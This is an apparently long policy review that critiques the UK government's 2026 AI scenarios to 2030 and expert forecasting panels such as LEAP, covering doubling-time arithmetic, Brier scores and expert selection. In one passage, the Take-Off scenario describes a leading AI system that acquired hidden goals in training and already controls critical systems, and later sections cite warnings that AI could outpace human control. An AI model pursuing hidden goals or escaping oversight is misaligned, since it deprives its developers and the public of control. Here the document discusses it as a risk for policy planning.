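The office groups the scenarios by how fast AI improves compared with current trends. If progress slows, AI in 2030 outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. It writes nearly all code, but people are still better at open-ended work, such as negotiating or setting goals. If progress continues on its current trend, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, because AI systems have automated AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next.

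| Scale | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Slows | Slows | Continues | Continues | Takes off |
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

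In Slow Burn, AI share prices fall sharply in 2028 and the economy gains little from the technology. In Open Frontier, the market also corrects that year, but because cheap open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones. The open models help both small firms and criminals, and Chinese systems become the default outside the US and Europe.

The two middle scenarios have the same AI but very different economies. In Augmented Growth, firms mostly use AI to produce more with the staff they have, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, firms use it to replace staff, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Unemployment cuts consumer spending, and much of the profit goes to two American companies, so the UK grows more slowly.

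In Take-Off, the leading American system has picked up hidden goals during training. It already controls critical systems, and its developers dismiss the warning signs because China is close behind.

Even the lowest score on the capability scale, 1, means AI that is substantially better than in 2026, and in both of the slow scenarios progress slows only after 2028. None of the five scenarios covers a stall like the one in the OECD's review four months earlier. One of the office's key findings is that "AI capabilities will continue to increase", but the scenarios aren't evidence for this because the office assumed it in all five. The office may still be right that a stall is implausible.

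### The favourable scenario

The UK government's first set of scenarios had no favourable one, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government intervention. The office added Augmented Growth to balance risks and opportunities. The scenario has problems, such as workers who can no longer do their jobs when the AI fails, but many ministers would want this future.

It also fills a gap in the first set, where global cooperation never scored above 3. In Augmented Growth, at least allies have agreed on AI safety standards, although some countries may be cheating.

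The office doesn't explain how this is consistent with its policy-off rule. The allies that set the standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs, so the UK has presumably agreed to some standards. AI has also transformed public services, many of which the government runs. The experts of 2023 may have been right that a good outcome needs intervention, and the office has included some without saying so. An official who tests a new safety law against Augmented Growth should therefore check which British policies the scenario already contains. Otherwise, the law may look unnecessary only because the scenario already includes something like it.

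### Combinations that disappeared

The office merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into Take-Off, where developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" had been the only scenario with both very capable AI and open access. The office also lowered capability from 3 to 1 in the successor to "AI Wild West". As a result, in the new scenarios, open models reach the frontier only if progress slows.

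The office's own evidence gives reason to doubt that link. The office notes that the gap between open and closed models has shortened "despite rapid recent progress", and cites an estimate of about three months. In the Transformation Economy scenario, the gap has grown to around 18 months. That could happen, but in 2025 and early 2026 progress was roughly as fast as the scenario assumes, with open models close behind. A department that wants to plan for that combination has only the Augmented Growth scenario, in which the gap has partly narrowed and good defences contain most of the large-scale misuse.

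### Why there are no likelihoods

The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside the report's scope. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. It argues that more data or calculation can't resolve deep uncertainty. It expects the future to mix elements of several scenarios or to move from one to another.

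The overlap between scenarios is a good reason not to assign them probabilities. Probabilities make sense only if an observer in 2030 could say which scenario had happened, and a mixture of Slow Burn and Open Frontier would fit neither. The three trajectories don't have this problem, because progress will have slowed, continued or accelerated. With a clear definition of each, the office could have asked its experts how likely they were.

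The argument from deep uncertainty is less convincing, because the office makes predictions elsewhere. One key finding is that the frontier AI market "is expected to remain highly concentrated". In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, so the office apparently thinks that scenario is less likely than not. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reported the finding as something the government expects, which is a natural reading. Readers still get a forecast, but without a probability or any indication of how confident the office is.

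### Existential risk in 2023 and 2026

In the UK government's 2023 evidence paper, the office reported that many experts considered an existential threat from AI highly unlikely, although there wasn't enough evidence to rule it out. One of its key findings in 2026 is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention".

The two statements aren't comparable, so the new wording doesn't show a much higher estimate of the risk, even though it sounds like one. In the earlier statement, the office reported how likely experts thought the threat was. In the later one, it says only that the threat is possible, which it had already accepted in 2023. Somebody who puts the chance at 3% could agree with both. The experts may well have become more worried in between, but the office doesn't report their later views. The 2026 text also doesn't define "existential",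 whereas the 2023 paper did.

The scenarios also place the existential threat later than the headline suggests. It appears as the most extreme case in Take-Off's outlook to 2040, but not in any of the descriptions of 2030. The key findings do not make this timing clear.

Other British institutions have since used stronger language. According to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*, the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, reported wide agreement that a catastrophe caused by AI is a "realistic possibility" in the near to medium term. UK intelligence analysts use that phrase to mean a 40–50% probability. The institute may not have meant it so precisely, and a catastrophe need not be existential. An official comparing the three phrases could still conclude that the risk rose from 10–20% to about even in three years, though nobody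 has claimed this.

### How a trend figure goes out of date

Desk research on AI can be out of date on the day a government publishes it. The clearest example here concerns time horizons. In the introduction, the office cites METR's figures for software, which rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In the annex on evidence, it cites 2025 research that found time horizons double about every seven months, a much slower rate than METR's figures imply.

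The figures don't fit together:

1. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, which is 180 times as long as 4 minutes.
2. Doubling something 7.5 times multiplies it by about 180.
3. Those 7.5 doublings took 23 months, so each one took about three months.
4. With a doubling time of seven months, there would have been only 3.3 doublings in that period, and the 4 minutes would have grown to about 39 minutes.

Measurement error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even if the true figure for February 2026 was 6 hours, it would still have doubled about every three and a half months.

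The two figures probably differ because the seven-month one is a long-run average. METR's researchers calculated it in early 2025 from models going back to 2019, so it includes years when progress was slower. The three-month figure is based on two recent models, and recent models have improved faster. It is rough, because a rate calculated from two points depends on which models are chosen, but it is the better guide to the pace in early 2026.

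AISI saw a similar change in its own tests. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete autonomously had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. AISI was a partner in the scenarios, so someone on the project could probably have noticed that the seven-month figure was out of date.

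The difference matters because the office defines its middle trajectory as a continuation of current trends but doesn't specify the rate. The table shows what each doubling time implies, starting from 12 hours in February 2026 and counting a month of work as 160 hours.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes half of month-long software tasks | Spring 2028 | Early 2027 |
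| Task length in January 2030 | About 8 months of work | More than 200 years of work |

The last figure shouldn't be taken literally, because hardly any software task takes one person 200 years and the trend could change long before it reaches that point. But it shows that two officials could both assume that progress "continues" and still be planning for very different futures.

The office's description of the middle trajectory fits the slower rate better. It says AI in 2030 completes tasks that take an experienced person "a month or longer", but even at a doubling every seven months, AI would complete half of such software tasks by 2028. The comparison is a little unfair, because the office means AI that does many kinds of work dependably, which is much harder than succeeding half the time at software. It also drew on evidence besides METR's. Still, a department that picks the middle trajectory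 as a cautious central case may be assuming a slowdown without knowing it. The office could prevent this by adding a sentence that gives the rate it assumes and the date of the data behind it.

### How the health department used the scenarios

The scenarios avoid detail about particular sectors, and the office encourages departments to add their own. It gives a worked example from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios for a study of AI in health and care.

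The department assumed high AI capability because it wanted to examine how the UK would deploy, govern and profit from advanced AI, rather than whether such AI would exist. It then redefined the other uncertainties for its own purposes. Global cooperation, for example, became a question of whether the UK builds or buys its AI and how much influence it has over international standards.

It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It asked the same questions about the health system, the care system, patients, staff and equity for every scenario, to compare the answers. Finally, it interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, officials and people from the AI sector about whether the scenarios were credible and what they would mean for health and care. It anonymised the transcripts, coded them by theme and used the results to improve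 the scenarios.

This gave the department material its own policy teams could use and saved it from repeating two years of work on the future of AI. Coding the interviews also makes the summary less likely to reflect only the most striking remarks. The case study doesn't give the number of interviews or name a policy that changed as a result, so it is better evidence of how to adapt the scenarios than of whether adapting them helps.

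The department achieved this focus by removing the uncertainty about capability, but this can hide flaws in a policy. Suppose it decides to train fewer radiologists because AI will read most scans by 2032. In all three of its scenarios, AI is good enough for that. In Slow Burn, AI still needs people to step in now and then, and public opposition deters some hospitals from using it, so the NHS would be short of radiologists. The department's test would not have revealed this shortage, which the NHS couldn't correct quickly because radiologists take many years to train.

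Dropping the slow scenarios also reduced the variety in AI adoption. The department still listed adoption as uncertain, but its three remaining scenarios score 4, 5 and 4 for it. Its new definition of adoption, which includes whether the UK becomes locked into one supplier's platform, may have restored some of that variety. The department left labour displacement off its list of uncertainties, though it did look at effects on staff. The revision also lacks Open Frontier, the scenario where hospitals could cheaply run and adapt open models and where cyberattacks are most common.

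It is defensible to assume high capability, given how fast AI has improved. But a short check of the final plan against Slow Burn would have revealed the radiologist problem while keeping most of the focus.

Outside government, people have mostly used the scenarios as a reference. Londonderry Chamber's *ai scenarios 2030 five futures business leaders should be watching* recommends them to local firms for planning skills and investment, and Financial Express' *AI and 2030* uses them to explain why 2030 has become a common planning date. Neither piece questions the method. Global Government Forum covers the method but incorrectly describes the scales as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome. They run from low to high capability, security and so on.

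### The trajectories and the results since June

The most important new evidence concerns AI research, because automated research separates Take-Off from the other scenarios. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main result, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and it found no strong diminishing returns so far.

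AI may have more than doubled the speed of research itself. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase. If overall progress is twice as fast and only research has sped up, research must have sped up by more than a factor of two.

The assessment warrants caution because it covers one company and Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, so outsiders can't check all of it. The commentators also differ on what METR found, with Mowshowitz attributing most of the acceleration to AI and Linch almost all of it. The change would be quite modest at the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times.

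AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), expressed a similar view in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which they wrote on 29 November and AISI published the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying that AI which improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. According to Inc. Russia, they also wrote that shortages of computing power and data could slow progress, and that many of the letter's figures come from AI developers.

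Some forecasters have since brought their dates forward. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many people remain sceptical.

Fast progress in 2026 is compatible with all five of the office's scenarios, because even in the slow trajectory, progress slows only after 2028. AI's current abilities are harder to reconcile with the slow trajectory, in which AI outperforms experts at cybersecurity by 2030. In early December, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's most advanced cyber test, which AISI had expected to use for months, in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50. One test doesn't prove that AI is better than experts, but even if progress slowed from here, AI would probably end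 up above the level the office describes, at least in cybersecurity.

The results are more relevant to the choice between continuation and take-off. In the middle trajectory, AI automates much of AI research but runs into diminishing returns. METR hadn't seen strong diminishing returns by November, which is some evidence for take-off, and perhaps for an earlier start than the office's date of 2029. The results also make "continuation" even vaguer, because if the pace really has doubled, a department could extend either the trend from before October 2025 or the one after it.

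In their letter to the Prime Minister, AISI's directors wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Yet both scenarios in which progress continues score 4 or 5 for security, and only scenarios in which progress slows or takes off score poorly. A department therefore can't use the scenarios as they stand to test a plan against steady progress with weak security, which is close to what the directors warned about. It could build that test by lowering security from 4 to 2 in the Transformation Economy scenario and working out what would happen to services that depend on AI.

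## Expert panels that give numerical forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts for probabilities, which the Government Office for Science declined to give for its scenarios. Since June 2025, members of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) have answered a new set of forecasting questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's recruitment, payment and scoring in enough detail for an outsider to copy most of it.

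### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It looked for computer scientists through citations and top-rated conference papers, and for industry staff among contributors to leading models and employees of well-funded AI companies. It found economists through citations, conferences and an existing expert panel. To find policy experts, it listed 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within them, and generally picked five researchers at random from each. The institute also asked invitees to suggest two people who would probably agree with them and two who would probably disagree, which makes it harder for one like-minded group to fill the panel.

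The first three surveys included 339 experts: 119 from policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from industry and 68 economists. The same questions go to about 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Experts earn about $167 per survey, and superforecasters earn half that. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

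Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's recruitment lists joined, and they weren't typical of the rest. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of invitees, while staff of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. The institute corrects for this by giving some answers more weight, which Murphy and colleagues found hardly changed the main results. But weighting only works for traits that have been measured, so it would not correct for researchers declining because they find forecasting pointless.

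### Questions with a fixed test

Each survey has five or six questions. For a yes-or-no event, experts give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give three values, which divide the possible outcomes into four equally likely parts. The median expert answered 9%, 18% and 28% when asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030. These answers mean a one-in-four chance that the share is below 9%, an even chance that it is above 18%, and a one-in-four chance that it is above 28%.

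The institute settles questions with published data where it can. Where no data exist, it plans to ask the panel on the due date for its best estimate of the true value.

A strictly worded forecasting question can exclude events that most people would count. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension did not count because both models had already been released. An official who wants to know whether governments will intervene at all would need a different question.

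Careful wording doesn't always work either. The institute discarded a question about AI in schools because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. A subtler problem affected the question about working hours, which showed experts a current figure of 2% from a draft paper whose authors later revised their estimate to between 1.6% and 6.6%. Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%, and describe the 18% forecast as more than a fourfold rise. But it was a ninefold rise from the figure the experts saw, and they might have answered differently if they had seen the newer one.

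### The forecasts of 2026 and the results so far

The best-known forecast concerns AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as the human worker. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

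The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI does not account for the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057 if it rises evenly between the 2050 and 2065 figures. These estimates are approximate, since the two medians may come from different people. The panel's forecast is still more informative for an official than the UK's 2023 range of 2025 to never, because the answers share a definition and give some indication of where opinion is concentrated.

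However, nobody is likely to score this forecast as written, because that would take a vote of the panel, and the institute has only committed to running the panel for at least three years, rather than up to 2100.

Shorter questions are easier to check. The table gives three of them.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
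| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026 | 14% | 33% |
| Best score on FrontierMath's three easier tiers by 2030 | 75% | 97.6% on the hardest tier by September 2026 |

The 80% time horizon is stricter than the 50% version in earlier sections because it requires the model to succeed four times out of five. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart. The preview's time horizon was already most of the way to the level experts had expected by December, and it exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours.

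The experts' longer forecast looks even more cautious. They gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. An increase from 3.1 hours to 8 is about 1.4 doublings. The Government Office for Science cited two doubling rates, and at the older and slower one, seven months, the horizon would reach 8 hours in early 2027. The experts may expect progress to slow sharply, or they may doubt that METR will be able to measure such long tasks reliably.

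The programming forecast was proved wrong sooner. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

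A reader commented under that post with a reason not to make too much of this, which is that the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 points. The forecast of 14% meant about two problems solved and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the forecast was wrong by about three problems. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but they had solved three different problems between them.

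The FrontierMath question remains formally open because the 97.6% that QbitAI reported for GPT-6 Astra comes from a different, corrected set of problems. But a model that does that well on the hardest tier would be unlikely to score below 75% on the easier ones.

Forecasters in a separate survey about AI progress in 2025 did better. Epoch AI, which checked their forecasts, describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional who expected human-level AI by 2040. The median forecast was mostly accurate on five tests related to AI research, so at least this group was able to predict benchmark scores a year ahead in that year.

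### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The formula rewards people for giving the probability they believe. Suppose an expert thinks an event has a 30% chance.

- If she says 30%, she expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.
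- If she says 10% to look decisive, she expects 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25.
- If she says 50% to be safe, she also expects 0.25.

In general, a forecaster's expected penalty for misreporting is the square of the difference between the forecast she believes and the one she reports. Prizes can weaken this incentive to be honest. If only the top few forecasters win money, someone who gambles on an extreme answer may have a better chance of winning than someone who answers honestly, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge.

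In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists in various fields about threats to humanity, along with shorter questions on AI, energy and weapons. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. The table adds the three other AI results that the institute highlights, each treated as an event that happened.

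| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Specialists' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Average | | 0.82 | | 0.58 |

Both groups would have scored much better by answering 50% to everything. One bad score could be bad luck, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. Luck is a less plausible explanation for four errors in the same direction, though the errors aren't independent, since anyone who misjudged the general pace of AI would probably have got all four wrong.

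The forecasters were also less accurate on AI than on other subjects. Across all 38 questions settled so far, superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own fields. As with AI, specialists expected faster progress in energy than superforecasters did, but in energy this made their forecasts worse. They predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

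The forecasters compared least favorably with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters could not beat either rule. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend line. The institute points out that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules. Even so, a government that pays for a panel should also score a trend line on the same questions to see what the experts add.

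### Weighting experts by their record

A median counts every expert equally, including those who are usually wrong. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known alternative, which engineers and regulators have used for risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. In his method, the organisers mix the real questions with about ten test questions whose answers they know and the experts don't. Every expert gives a low, a middle and a high value for each question. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time, and above the high value 5% of the time.

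Cooke's method then gives each expert two scores. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done at least this badly by chance. The informativeness score rises as the expert's ranges get narrower. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and organisers usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

For example, two experts might give equally narrow ranges for ten test questions. Eight true values fall inside the first expert's ranges, four on each side of her middle values, while one falls below her range and one above. Her calibration score is about 0.83. For the second expert, four true values are above his high values, and the other six fall inside his ranges, three on each side of his middle values. His score is about 0.008, so her answers get about 100 times as much weight as his. With a cut-off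 of 0.05, the organisers would ignore his answers to the real questions, regardless of his reputation.

The method depends on good test questions, which are hard to find for future AI. A volcanologist can estimate measurements from an eruption she hasn't studied, but AI experts follow each other's results closely, so a question about last year's models mostly tests memory. Questions about next year's models avoid that problem, but the organisers have to wait for the answers, and the technology may have changed by the time they can calculate the experts' weights.

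Unpublished results might help. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute could ask experts to predict the scores of models it had tested but not yet reported on. Some company staff would already know the scores and would have to abstain, as some LEAP members do when they have inside information.

It is harder to tell whether accuracy on short-run questions carries over to long-run ones. LEAP's designers hope eventually to identify the members who are most accurate in the short run and see what they forecast for the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and views on the risks to humanity by 2100. Weighting forecasters by their record would therefore have done little to settle the disagreement between optimists and pessimists. Questions due in 2030 will provide another test.

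### How few people can stand behind a median

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop to find the policies that would most reduce the risk from AI that doesn't do what people intend. It took place in spring 2023, judging by the events their write-up describes. The workshop used four scenarios, which differed in how suddenly AI would advance and how far countries and companies would cooperate. Experts and professional forecasters identified developments that could lead to each scenario, ranked them, matched the top twenty or so with possible policies, and made forecasts about the results.

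One question was whether more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. The median forecasts were 51% and 68% under different hardware policies. With only five or six forecasts per question, a gap of that size could reflect who was on the panel rather than the effect of the policy. For example, if five forecasters say 30%, 45%, 51%, 68% and 80%, the median is 51%. Replacing the first forecaster with someone who says 75% raises the median to 68%, even though the other four forecasts stay the same.

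An organiser can learn little about a whole field's views from five answers. If the experts are chosen at random, each has an even chance of answering above the field's true median, so the chance that all five land on the same side of it is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. To be roughly 94% sure of including the true median, the organiser therefore has to report the full range of answers, which is 30% to 80% in this example. With 250 randomly chosen experts, the range between about the 44th and 56th percentiles of their answers would give the same confidence.

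Small panels can still be a sensible first step. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about how much AI might speed up its own development, given various hypothetical test results. They called the survey an initial pilot. It was partly meant to find out where experts disagree most, which takes far fewer people than estimating a probability.

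### Whether to put numbers on expert judgement

The Government Office for Science said in 2023 that quantitative forecasts of AI leave out regulation and public acceptance, rest on assumptions that may turn out to be false, and are often made by people with narrow expertise.

All of this also applies to forecasts in words. When the office wrote in the same paper that autonomous agents needed "substantial" research, it was also relying on assumptions about technology, and on experts who may have known little about how companies invest, but nobody can show that "substantial" was wrong. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the mathematics olympiad seems a worse judgement than anything in the UK paper only because the UK paper's wording makes the comparison impossible.

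A panel can also address some of these faults. LEAP includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, asks about regulation separately, and collects written reasons, where readers can look for the assumptions. Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between the four groups of experts, so narrow expertise may matter less than the office feared, at least for the questions they asked.

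The office would have a stronger case if it argued that people can mistake a median for an agreed answer, even where experts are far apart. A quarter of LEAP's experts think that most sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI, and another quarter think the share will be below 10%. Across the questions where experts gave ranges, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A minister who sees only the median would miss both, so there is reason to add a line giving the spread.

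Numerical forecasts have the least advantage over verbal ones when the event is a rare disaster. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and one of 0.08% gets practically zero, so no realistic number of such questions would show who was right. An official can still learn from the figures that these experts mean something much lower than the 10–20% that "highly unlikely" stands for on the UK yardstick, so the figures are clearer than words even if they are no easier to check.

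Panels can also forecast an outcome separately for each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what losses from cybercrime Americans would report to the FBI in 2031. The median expert forecast was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly to 2030 and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. A department could use those figures to plan for each scenario without relying on anyone's estimate of which is more likely. However, only the forecast for the scenario that happens can be tested.

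### Who pays for the panels and who uses them

The US government paid for much of the groundwork through its intelligence research agency, IARPA, which sponsored the geopolitical tournaments that identified most of the superforecasters. LEAP's own funding is private, and Murphy and colleagues name its sources as Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk, and an individual, Craig Falls. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 over two years for the panel, a small sum compared with a government research budget.

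Governments are known to have used the panel only indirectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments requested, cites the institute's forecasts, and Metaculus designed its workshop series to support American policymakers. No published account of either project names a government that commissioned it or based a decision on it. A department could use the panel more directly with little effort, since anyone can suggest questions to LEAP through an online form.

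The Forecasting Research Institute has also started to produce forecasts without a human panel. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the probability of catastrophes, updated in close to real time. The institute says the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy. Using them would remove the month between surveys and most of the cost. But nobody can yet score either the models or human panels on catastrophes, and a government that used the models would be relying on AI systems to assess the danger of AI.

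## How the choice of contributors shapes the evidence

Unlike the Forecasting Research Institute, which publishes the rules it uses to pick its panel, the Government Office for Science publishes only a list of names. Readers who want to know whose views its papers contain have to start by counting the names on that list.

### Who is on the UK's lists

The Government Office for Science named 50 people in its 2023 evidence paper and 16 outside experts in its 2026 scenarios. In the counts below, company staff include anyone with a post at a company, even the three people on the 2023 list who are also professors.

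| Employer | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15 | 3 |
| Universities | 25 | 8 |
| Research institutes, think tanks and similar bodies | 5 | 5 |
| UK public bodies | 3 | 0 |
| OECD | 2 | 0 |

Google DeepMind has seven of the 50 contributors, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Microsoft has two, and Anthropic, Cohere, Conjecture, IBM, OpenAI and Stability AI have one each. Nobody on the list worked for Meta, Amazon or Apple, although the paper includes speculation about the plans of all three.

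Judging by each person's first listed employer, 44 of the 50 worked for UK-based organisations, though ten of those were at Google DeepMind, IBM or Microsoft, which are American-owned. Of the other six, three had American employers, one was in Canada and two were at the OECD in Paris. Disciplines are harder to count because many entries give only a university. Those whose job titles name a field include one professor each of economics, law and ethics, and at least two people who work in hospitals.

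Both papers also acknowledge help from officials. Staff from 18 public bodies contributed in 2023, and 13 sent people to the workshops for the 2026 revision. Neither list includes a trade union, a consumer group or a civil liberties organisation.

Five people appear on both lists: Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, the economist Anton Korinek, Jessica Montgomery of Cambridge, and Hamish Hobbs, who had moved from the OECD to a British think tank. They make up almost a third of the 2026 list.

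The 2023 paper's list of contributors includes seven people from Google DeepMind, but it doesn't show how much influence they had. They could have shaped the paper's whole argument, or each could have corrected one paragraph.

### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

The office warned that commercial incentives were "highly likely" to influence what industry figures, the contributors who knew most, say in public and in private. The paper's yardstick defines "highly likely" as a chance of 80–90%. Private statements presumably include what company staff tell officials, so the warning covers 15 of the paper's own 50 contributors.

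Contributors' interests can bias their evidence in different directions. To attract investors, a company might exaggerate what its next model will do, and to avoid regulation, it might play down the danger. It might instead exaggerate the danger if strict rules would hurt smaller rivals more than they would hurt the company. Outsiders can have a stake too. A researcher funded to study catastrophic risk, for example, has a reason to think the risk is serious.

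In one place, the office attributed the view that some form of AGI was possible within 5–10 years to "several at Frontier laboratories", so readers who distrust the laboratories can discount it. But it didn't say which contributors judged that open-source models would not catch up. At least eight of the 50 contributors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which sold access to closed models, and only one worked for Stability AI, known for releasing its models openly. The judgement may have been the same without any of them, but the paper doesn't separate the views of company staff from those of independent experts.

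Officials can also give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's own interests. An employee who says that his company's safety tests miss dangerous behaviour is more credible than one who says they work well, because the first statement harms his employer.

By 2026 the office had another source, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and was a partner in the revision. Only one of the 16 outside experts worked for a frontier AI company. The institute does not need to impress investors, but it depends on developers for access to some of what it studies.

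### Referral and overlapping networks

The quickest way to find an expert is to ask another expert. But the people an expert recommends will often be colleagues, former students or co-authors, who have read the same papers and may overlook the same things.

The office doesn't say whether it worked this way in 2023. Five of its contributors were at the University of Edinburgh and three at the University of Birmingham, two of whom also worked for the same hospital trust. Referral could explain these clusters, or Edinburgh may have a lot of AI researchers.

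The overlap between different governments' exercises is clearer. Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, both on the UK's 2023 list, later wrote the OECD's review of AI progress to 2030. Hobbs then advised on the UK's 2026 scenarios, which cite that review. Nick Jennings, also on the 2023 list, was one of the OECD's nine interviewees and a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Geoffrey Hinton was on the list and advised the Safety Report too.

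None of this is improper, and small countries could hardly avoid it in a small field. But an official who finds that the UK, the OECD and the Safety Report agree has much less than three independent opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute asks invitees to name people who would disagree with them, which reduces the problem with little effort and which any government could copy.

### What each discipline asks

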